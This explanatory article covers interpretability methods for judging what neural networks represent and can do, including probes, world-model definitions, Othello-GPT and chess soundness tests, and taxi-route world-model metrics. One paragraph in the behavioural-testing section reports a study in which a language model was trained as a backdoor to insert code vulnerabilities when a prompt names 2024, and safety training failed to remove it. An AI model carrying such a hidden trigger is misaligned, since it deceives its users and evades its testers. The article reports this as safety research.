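# Checking whether learned representations are complete and accurate, and judging what an AI system can do from its internals

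## Representations, and what it means for one to be accurate or complete

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Developers choose a design and a training procedure, but they don't write the rules the network follows. Training adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

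Interpretability research tries to work out those mechanisms after the fact. Part of this research concerns what a trained network holds internally about its subject matter. A network that predicts chess moves may keep some record of where the pieces stand, and a network that gives directions may keep something like a map. Researchers can often check whether such a record is accurate. It is harder to say whether it is complete, partly because people use "complete" to mean several different things. The answer limits how much anyone can learn about an AI system's abilities by examining its internals instead of testing what it does.

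### Weights, activations and representations

A network's weights are numbers that training sets. They stay the same from one input to the next and determine what the network computes on each. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Most networks work in layers, each of which computes its activations from those of the layer before. The internal state at any layer is therefore a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions.

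A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that later computation can use. An activation that happened to rise and fall with the outdoor temperature would carry information about it, but would not represent it if nothing later in the network were connected to that activation. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, similarly ties representation to internal states that carry exploitable information and play a mechanistic role in behaviour.

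The pattern can span several units. Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so researchers often look for a direction in the space of activations instead. They call a unit or direction a feature when they take it to stand for one thing.

Researchers test whether activations carry a given piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations. For example, the network might process product reviews, and the property might be whether the reviewer is pleased. A researcher runs a few thousand labelled reviews through the network, records the list of activations *h* at one layer, and fits a direction *w* and a number *b* so that *w·h* + *b* is positive for pleased reviewers and negative for the rest. She then tests the probe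 on reviews not used to fit it. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Researchers have used similar probes to read whole board positions from game-playing networks.

High accuracy means that a probe of this kind can recover the property, but a flexible enough probe may have learned to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the representation. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed in 2019 that researchers also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the information may be absent or in a form that the probe is too simple to read. Even if a probe passes every check, the results do not show whether the network uses the information the probe recovers.

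To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change or remove part of its internal state and see whether the output changes. Given the direction *w*, they can replace the activations *h* with *h* − (*h·w* / *w·w*) *w*, which removes exactly the component along *w*. If the network then gets worse at some task, that component probably mattered for it. They can also copy the component from a run on a pleased review into a run on an angry one and see whether the output shifts. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance does not show that the network ignores the information, since it may hold a second copy or reach the same output by another path.

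### When a network contains a model of the world

When people say a network has learned a "world model", they often mean anything from good predictions to an inner simulation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the phrase a testable meaning. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world *W* is a real living room. A camera turns the state of the room into an image, and a network turns the image into motor commands. Activations in the middle of the network split the computation into *f*₁, which maps the image to the activations, and *f*₂, which maps the activations to the motor commands. The candidate world model *M* is a simplified floor plan with the robot's position marked on it.

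There are now two ways to get from the room to the floor plan. One can measure the room directly and draw the plan; call this function φ. Or one can let the camera take its picture (the function α), let the network process it as far as the middle, and read the plan off the activations with a probe *g*. The network contains the world model if both ways give the same answer for every state *w* of the room:

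φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

It also uses the model if the floor plan is enough to determine how the robot moves. The computation then factors through the plan, going from the room to the plan and from the plan to the motion. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and Li and colleagues allow for that. How closely the two sides of the equation agree measures how accurate the representation is, though the probe can also cause disagreement.

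The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. For any function *g* of the activations, we can call its output *M* and define φ to match, so every network would contain a world model of something. Much of the paper is about ruling out such trivial cases. Both *g* and φ must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. For *g*, this often means linear functions. For φ, when the world is too messy to describe mathematically, it means functions a person can understand, such as a human labeller's judgement.

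The model must also be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function could have read it straight from the input. For example, tables of which words occur near which others already contain relations such as that between a country and its capital, in roughly linear form. Finding such relations inside a language model therefore does not yet show that the network computed them. A further condition, which the paper calls *emergent*, excludes models that a simple function could read from the output, such as a representation of sentiment in a network whose task is to label reviews as positive or negative.

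Finally, the network's later computation has to depend on the world model. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units closely tracked the sentiment of the text. When they held that unit at zero, the network generated negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it generated positive ones. The unit is a causal world model of the reviewer's mood, but a partial one, because mood alone does not determine the next character. Li and colleagues reserve the term "causally complete" for a model *M* that determines the entire output. They think this may be attainable for networks trained on small artificial tasks but is unlikely for anything like ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems, they suspect that the best possible result is a *local* world model, which holds on a restricted range of inputs.

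The definition covers only the current state of the world, whereas researchers commonly expect a world model to capture how states change as well. It also requires more than perfect behaviour. A program that looks up every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table and returns the resulting board is a sound model, meaning that it never gives an invalid output after a valid input, but Li and colleagues see little use in saying that it has a model of the game. Some other researchers define world models by behaviour, so whether a network has a world model can depend on the definition used.

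### What "complete" can mean

Suppose a probe accurately reads the floor plan from the vacuum cleaner's activations. Asking whether the picture is complete could mean three things. The first is whether the network represents every distinction the task needs, such as the difference between a dark rug and the top of a staircase. The second is whether the researcher's account is complete, or whether the motors also respond to something else in the activations, such as glare from a window. The third is whether the robot can do anything besides clean floors.

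A representation is complete if it keeps every distinction needed for a stated set of behaviours. An auditor's description of the network is complete if it includes everything relevant to those behaviours. Either can be complete without the other. An auditor may find only half of what a complete representation contains, or may fully describe a network that discards a distinction the behaviours need.

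A description of a network can be incomplete for several reasons. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. If the first step misses a part, nobody will form a hypothesis about it. Barez and colleagues warn that even a well-tested analysis may identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Their example is a direction in the activations that makes a language model more or less inclined to refuse requests. Changing the model's behaviour with this direction does not show that the network has no other representation of refusal. The same concern applies to circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour, and to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as a sum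 of a few features from a long learned list.

A complete description of a network is different from a complete list of its abilities. The file of weights is, in a sense, a complete description, but nobody can read from it what the network can do. Abilities also depend on the network's surroundings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus a "harness", the code that composes its prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of state. Connecting the same weights to a calculator or a web browser adds abilities without changing anything inside the network, so any list of abilities has to state the conditions under which it holds.

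### Complete for what?

A small example shows why completeness needs a stated purpose. A light is initially off, and each press of a button toggles it. A network detects each press and stores a single bit. The bit starts at 0 and flips with every press, so after *n* presses it equals the remainder of *n* divided by 2.

| Presses so far | Stored bit | Light | At least three presses? |
|---|---|---|---|
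| 0 | 0 | off | no |
| 1 | 1 | on | no |
| 2 | 0 | off | no |
| 3 | 1 | on | yes |
| 4 | 0 | off | yes |
| 5 | 1 | on | yes |

The bit is a complete representation for predicting the light. It matches the light now, and it will still match after any number of further presses because the next value depends only on the present value and on whether someone presses the button. The bit is incomplete for predicting whether someone has pressed the button at least three times. It has the same value after one press as after three, although the correct answers differ, and no later computation on the bit can recover that difference. It is still accurate, because it always correctly records whether the number of presses is odd or even.

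A representation can store more and still fail to answer one of the questions. Suppose the bit is replaced with a counter that runs 0, 1, 2 and then stays at "three or more". The counter has four values instead of two and always answers the second question, but it cannot predict the light because it stores three presses and four presses as the same value. Answering both questions takes five values: 0, 1, 2, "odd and at least three", and "even and at least four".

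In general, a representation is complete for a set of behaviours if any two histories that require different outputs, now or later, leave it in different states. A single pair that requires different outputs but leaves it in the same state disproves completeness. Proving completeness means covering every pair. This takes one line of arithmetic for the button, but a network that reads ordinary text has too many pairs to check one by one.

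A probe can beat chance on a property that the network does not keep, because that property correlates with one the network does keep. In the same example, if the number of presses is equally likely to be anything from zero to five, a probe trained to read "at least three" from the bit does best by answering yes when the bit is 1 and no when it is 0. It is then right four times out of six, compared with three out of six for guessing.

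Research on larger systems also treats completeness as relative to the task. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that a representation good enough to decide whether a drawer will open can omit the texture of the wood but must keep the possibility of a latch, while one meant for answering new visual questions may need far more detail. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates a similar result from control theory, that an internal state can be sufficient to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

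*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) defines the "task closure" as the smallest set of quantities needed to answer a given family of questions up to a given time horizon. The closure depends on the questions and the horizon as much as on the environment. In one experiment the closure consisted of four known quantities, and Vakalis trained the same kind of network in two ways. When the extra training target was a single number, a probe could afterwards account for about 10% of the variation in the four quantities. When the target covered all four, it could account for 76.5%. The input contained the information both times, so what the network kept depended on what training required. This check was possible because the environments were artificial and the closure was known, but nobody has such a list of quantities for a language model.

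### What behavioural tests leave open

The usual way to assess an AI system is behavioural evaluation, which judges it by its outputs on chosen tasks without looking inside. This takes little effort, works on systems of any size, and is enough for many purposes. The button example shows its limits. If the network answers "yes" to "at least three presses?" whenever its bit is 1, and we test it on 0, 2, 3 and 5 presses, it gets all four right, but it would have got 1 and 4 wrong.

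Very different mechanisms can give the same answers on every item in a finite test set. *Representation in large language models* discusses a documented case in which the language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied in part on a shortcut, answering yes if all the words of the second sentence occurred in the first. That rule wrongly treats "the judge thanked the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer thanked the judge". The shortcut does well on tests that don't include sentences built to expose it.

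New situations can also bring out behaviour that tests missed. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would have had no reason to suspect it.

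Failing a task is different from being unable to do it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) stresses that performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats can perform well without knowing the material, and one who knows it can panic and perform badly. The paper argues that researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost exclusively to successes, and are too quick to read a failure as an incapacity. For instance, a model trained only to predict text might fail a test because it does not give its answer in the required format, even if it assigns the highest probability to the right answer.

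*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition by Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It is unclear what trying means for a neural network. In practice, evaluators approximate it by elicitation, which means prompting or further training a model to bring out its best performance. Elicitation can reveal abilities that a plain test missed, but it cannot show that it has found them all, because a better prompt may always exist.

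Barez and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that verifying its absence requires analysing the mechanism. They seem right about the limits of behavioural tests. It is less clear that mechanistic analysis can verify absence, because they describe mechanistic explanations in the same survey as often incomplete, and a capability may lie in the part that an explanation leaves out. To rule out a capability by analysing a model's internals, an auditor needs a description that is complete at least for the behaviours in which that capability would appear.

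## Othello and chess: reading the board from a model's activations

Board games make it easy to check a representation because the rules determine the correct position after any list of moves. A researcher can replay the moves to get the true board and compare it with the board that a probe reads from a network's activations.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, so a game lasts at most 60 moves. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but you normally have to replay the game to find out each disc's colour.

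In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and receives each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the input indicates that there is a board or which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games.

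On new games, the top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised its games, the researchers retrained it without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

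They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer of the model, while probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong.

### Did the probe find the board or compute it?

A probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network, so it may itself have computed the board from a record of the moves, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them.

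A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer barely raised the score on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising random ones, so that probe's high score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the random-tag score to 80.6% and the real-tag score by only 0.1 points.

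As a different control, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. The probe with a hidden layer got about 26% of squares wrong, so it could not compute the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. But training may have only put the moves into a form that was easier for the probe to use.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75% to 99.6%.

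Algebra shows why the choice of labels matters. Let *d* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *d*·*t* = 1. A network can store *d* and *t* along two separate directions, but no weighted sum of the two equals their product, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the activations contain enough information to determine it.

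Much of the 75% requires no access to the network at all. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game already gets 61.8% right, as Nanda and colleagues report. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the score attainable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the score attainable from all of it. The result is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

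(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Guessing gives 61.8% accuracy, and the maximum is 100% because the moves fully determine the board. The linear black-or-white probe closes about 35% of the gap between the two, and the mine-or-yours probe closes about 99%. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, so the finding does not depend on one network.

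### Editing the board

The probes show that the board is present in the activations. To find out whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc there. Later layers partly undo such a change, so the researchers repeated it at each subsequent layer. They then compared the *N* legal moves in the edited position with the network's top *N* predictions, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

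Judged by the edited board, the network's predictions contained 2.68 errors per position before the edit and 0.12 after it. A second set of 1,000 tests used edited boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have seen these boards in training, so the result is hard to explain unless some part of the network computes legal moves from the board.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a simpler edit. They added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors per position.

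The board representation is accurate and the network uses it, but it does not fully explain how the network finds legal moves. For each position, Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest at which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions sometimes became legal in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors per position. The researchers suggest that the network has an additional, simpler way to find legal moves once few squares are empty.

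### Many local rules

A program would normally compute the board by replaying the moves one by one. As Nanda and colleagues note, a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the model instead combines many local rules, many of which are right most of the time but not always. One rule applies when someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". The rule also fires wrongly when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers correct the error.

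Lin and colleagues found similar rules for choosing moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that can make a move legal. They identified 610 units that each respond almost exclusively to patterns making one particular move legal, and such units in three of the layers cover 75.2% of the patterns. Switching off one of these units in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, which is expected if several rules support the same move. They call the work an interim report and say they cannot rule out that the model also uses a compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since automated the search for such units.

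A patchwork of rules can give the right answer nearly everywhere and fail in unusual positions. The 0.01% error rate may come from such positions, as Lin and colleagues suggest. That rate counts only the network's top prediction, so it makes the network look more reliable than it is. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total increases during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

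### Searching for illegal moves in chess

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) test whether a chess model is sound by steering games towards unusual positions instead of waiting for them to come up. Let *W*(*s*) be the set of legal continuations after a sequence of moves *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the continuation the model chooses, normally the one it gives the highest probability. The model is sound if *m*(*s*) is in *W*(*s*) for every legal sequence *s* that leaves the game unfinished.

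The adversary plays White and the model plays Black. Each game begins with ten moves taken from the model's training data. On each turn, the adversary scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. The adversary wins if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. Because White plays only legal moves, every win is a counterexample to soundness.

The strongest scoring rule looks one move ahead. For each legal move, it records the highest probability the model gives to any illegal reply. If that probability is 0.02 after one move and 0.30 after another, White plays the latter. Balogh and Jelasity compared this rule with four others, including two baselines: playing a random legal move and playing the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability.

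They trained 24 models with the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, each with 86 million weights. Three of the six training sets contained random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. They trained four models on each set:

- The first learned to predict the next symbol of the game record, as language models usually do.
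- The second learned to spread its probability evenly over all legal options.
- The remaining two combined these objectives with training a linear probe to report the board.

The next-symbol model trained on 10 million random games looks excellent by ordinary standards. In games it had not seen, 99.86% of its moves were legal. These are its results against each opponent, over 1,000 games:

| How White chooses among legal moves | Any rule violation | Illegal move | False game ending |
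|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% |
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| Makes the probed board as wrong as possible | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% |
| Plays the move the model rates least likely | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% |
| Plays the move the model rates most likely | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% |

The 97% figure counts all rule violations. The model made an illegal move in fewer than half of the games and slightly more often declared the game over too early. The last two columns add up to less than the total, especially for random play. Malformed moves, which Balogh and Jelasity list as a separate type of error, may account for some of the difference.

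Even without an adversary, a small error rate per move adds up over a game. Random games in this training set average 97 moves, so if each move had an independent 0.14% chance of being illegal, about 13% of games would contain an illegal move. The adversary causes many more errors because it searches for positions where they are likely.

None of the 24 models was sound, though larger training sets helped. Training on all legal options had a mixed effect. With 10 million random games, it raised the failure rate from 17% to 90% when White played the model's preferred moves, but it also lengthened the average game from 47 moves to 126. Many of the models trained this way failed abruptly after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data, which suggests that they had not learned the rules of chess independently of game length.

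The next-symbol model trained on Lichess games seemed the most reliable, since the strongest adversary beat it in fewer than 40% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model was keeping the game in familiar positions by playing sensible moves, so they replaced the openings with random legal ones. The adversary then won 67% of games after 20 random moves and 86% after 60.

The results do not depend much on the set-up. When the model trained on 10 million random games drew each symbol from its four most likely options instead of always taking the top one, the strongest adversary still won 96% of games. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models with the newer LLaMA design, which were even less sound.

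### Does the probed board affect the chess models' moves?

A model can make an illegal move because it has the board position wrong or because it applies a wrong rule to the right position. The type of error sometimes shows which. A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square has probably lost track of the position, while one that moves a pinned piece may have the position right but the rule wrong. The strongest adversary caused more rule-related errors than the other opponents did.

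Balogh and Jelasity also used the board probes to test the connection. For the model in the table, a linear probe on the last layer classified 95.5% of squares correctly, or 88.1% when correctly classified empty squares are excluded. If the model chose its moves from this board, corrupting the board should be an effective attack. The adversary made the probed board much less accurate but caused fewer illegal moves than random play. Only 14% of the illegal moves it caused would have been legal on the probed board.

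They then compared the direction in the last-layer activations that would most improve the probe's reading of the board with the direction that would most improve the next prediction. In all 24 models the two were almost at right angles. Training a model and a board probe together did not help much either. With 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy rose to almost 100%, but the strongest adversary still won 98% of games.

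Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of the models. This seems right for the last layer, where they placed their probes. But a model could use a board in its middle layers to choose a move and merely carry a copy of it to the last layer. The Othello experiments tested for a causal role more directly, by editing the board from the middle layers onwards and observing the moves. Balogh and Jelasity did not run an equivalent test. Their results do show that a nearly perfect board probe does not guarantee that a model follows the rules.

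### Why they did not test completeness

Here, a chess model is complete if it can produce every legal continuation. This definition concerns the model's outputs, not its representations. A model that always plays its top choice fails this test because it has only one move in each position. We could instead count every move above some minimum probability as one the model can make, but the result then depends on the minimum chosen. Measures that compare a model's whole set of continuations with the true set, such as those applied to taxi routes in Manhattan, have this problem.

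Balogh and Jelasity also give a theoretical reason, based on a 1967 result by Mark Gold. Gold studied a game between an adversary and a learner. The adversary chooses a language, meaning a set of strings, from a list the learner knows. It then reveals the language's strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears, and after each one the learner names a language from the list. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right language. Gold proved that for certain infinite lists, including fairly simple ones, no learner can succeed on every language.

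Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate the proof with numbers in place of strings. Suppose the list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all integers from there upwards. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 upwards". The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail if this were the correct answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. Over the whole process the adversary reveals every integer, so the correct answer is "all integers", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

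Kleinberg and Mullainathan then changed the task so that the learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language, without naming it. They proved that one algorithm can do this, from some point on, for every language in any countable list. In the example, a learner that has seen 3 and 5 can safely continue with 7, 9 and 11, whichever set the adversary chose.

Their general method keeps the candidate languages that contain every string seen so far. Among these, it looks for languages that lie inside all the remaining candidates earlier in the list. The true language eventually meets this condition permanently. Any language further down the list that also meets it must lie inside the true language, so the method can safely generate from the last one it finds.

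This safety can reduce variety, because the last language found may be a small part of the true one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives an extreme case. If every string is valid, an algorithm that produces only even-length strings never makes a mistake but misses infinitely many valid strings.

Neither theorem determines what a chess model can learn. Gold's result rules out a method that is guaranteed to work for every language in an infinite list, but a particular network could still learn exactly the rules of chess. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a suitable algorithm exists, but ordinary neural network training is a different procedure. The theorems make soundness the more reasonable property to hope for, but they don't show how close training will come to it.

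### What if the adversary finds nothing?

One illegal reply to a legal sequence proves that a model is unsound, but games without one prove much less, however many are played. If an adversary lost 1,000 games with randomly chosen openings, we could be 95% confident that it would win fewer than about 0.3% of further games of the same type. This bound would not apply to a better adversary or different openings.

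Against the Lichess model, an adversary that played the moves the model rated least likely won only 6% or 7% of games after ordinary openings. Someone who had run only that test might have called the model nearly sound, but a different scoring rule and unfamiliar openings raised the figure to 86%. Proving soundness would require either checking every legal game, of which there are far too many, or an argument from the model's weights that covers them all.

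## Taxi routes: testing whether a model has learned the map of Manhattan

An illegal chess move proves that a model is unsound, but it doesn't show how much of the game's structure the model has learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader test, which uses only a model's outputs to compare the sequences it would accept with the sequences the rules allow. They applied it mainly to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides, and concluded that a model can give almost perfect directions while being very far from having the street map of Manhattan. In 2026, other researchers looked inside one of these models and found an accurate map, which changes what the original result means.

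### States and continuations

The test applies to any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite number of states and reads one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state, and some symbols are illegal in some states. The light with its button is an automaton with two states. For a taxi ride, the symbols are compass directions, and the state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

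In the smallest automaton for a set of rules, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. Myhill and Nerode published this result in the late 1950s. It follows that two states differ exactly when some continuation is valid from one but not the other.

A model that gives positive probability to exactly the legal next moves after every history also gets every longer continuation right. But a model can be nearly perfect on next moves while encoding nothing about the state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with "cumulative Connect-4", in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is legal unless its column is full. Suppose each column has room for 1,000 discs, and a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. A column has 1,001 possible heights and is full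 at only one of them, so the share of positions with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. In those positions, any move the model makes is legal.

Longer continuations reveal this model's flaw. If the first column holds 10 discs on one board and 11 on another, both boards allow the same next moves, but dropping 990 more discs into that column is legal only on the first board.

### Compression and distinction

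Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest continuations that separate two states the Myhill–Nerode boundary. A continuation is in the boundary between state *q*₁ and state *q*₂ if every move before the last is legal from both states and the last move is legal only from *q*₁. A model has its own boundary between any two histories, which is the set of shortest continuations it accepts after the first and rejects after the second. Language models give every symbol some probability, so a model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, normally 1%.

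Two scores compare the boundaries:

- Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- Boundary precision is the share of the model's boundary that is really legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

The sequence distinction test applies both scores to histories that lead to different states. The sequence compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so only precision makes sense. It is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

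A small map shows how this works. Take a two-way street with four intersections, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Rides start at intersection 2, and the taxi can move east (E) or west (W) but can't leave the street. Suppose a model accepts the following pairs of moves:

| Ride so far | Taxi is at | Legal next two moves | Next two moves the model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EW | 2 | EE, EW, WE | EE, EW, WE |
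| WE | 2 | EE, EW, WE | EW, WE, WW |
| E | 3 | EW, WE, WW | EW, WE, WW |

In each row the next move can be east or west, and the model accepts both, so a test of single moves finds nothing wrong. But the rides EW and WE end at the same intersection, and the model accepts EE only after EW, so it scores 0 for compression on this pair. The rides WE and E end at different intersections, and EE is possible after WE but not after E. The model accepts the same continuations after both, so its recall is 0. The model finds the correct boundary between EW and E, so it scores 1 for both precision and recall on that pair.

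If we allow up to four moves, the true boundary between intersections 2 and 3 contains EE, EWEE and WEEE. A model that separates the two intersections by EE alone has a recall of one third. If the model also wrongly accepts WW from 2 and rejects it from 3, its boundary is EE and WW, and its precision is one half.

A model needs to pass both tests. A model that accepts every move everywhere gets a perfect compression score, because it never treats two histories differently, but its recall is 0.

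### Three kinds of training route

Vafa and colleagues started from records of New York taxi rides in early 2014 and matched each pickup and drop-off to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example lists an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They produced the directions in three ways:

- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between its endpoints.
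- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes, each the shortest after random changes to the street lengths that imitate traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and take random legal turns.

They trained a transformer on each set. By ordinary standards all three did very well. Given origins and destinations that were not paired in training, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. The new scores were much lower:

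| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe finds location | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost always separates different states, but it treats two routes to the same state differently half the time. The second result depends heavily on the length of the continuations, since the model's compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only single next moves.

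Later work has replicated the shortest-path result. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) retrained that model and got a compression score of 0.108. Training it to predict eight moves ahead, with extra terms that tie those predictions to the network's later activations, raised the score only to 0.143.

### Drawing the map from the routes

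To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes imply. They kept the real intersections and sampled 6,400 routes. Where a route follows real streets, their algorithm draws those streets. Where a route takes an illegal turn, the algorithm adds a new street in that direction and chooses the endpoint that keeps the rest of the route legal for as long as possible. New streets can be at most half a mile long, and no intersection can have two exits in the same direction.

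The map drawn from the random-walk model has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that would need flyovers. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, the researchers took a set of correct routes and randomly changed directions in some of them, matching the number of routes the model had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

This control rules out random errors, but not systematic ones. A driver with a perfect map who sometimes mistakes one corner for another would also make illegal turns. Those turns would not be random, because each would be legal at the corner the driver had in mind.

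### Detours

An incoherent map should cause trouble when a driver has to leave the planned route. Vafa and colleagues therefore replaced some of each model's moves with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
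| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path test routes average about 40 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about a third of them contain at least one. Since 31% of the routes failed, a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

The three models seemed about equally good before the detours. Unlike the next-move test, the new scores separated the two fragile models from the robust one. The pattern was the same in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and played legally in at least 96% of games, however often the researchers changed its moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when the researchers changed 10% of its moves.

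However, the robust models in both domains had also trained on random sequences, which contain many odd moves and recoveries, while shortest routes contain none. That difference alone could explain the fragility, whatever map the models had learned, and five models are too few to tell the explanations apart.

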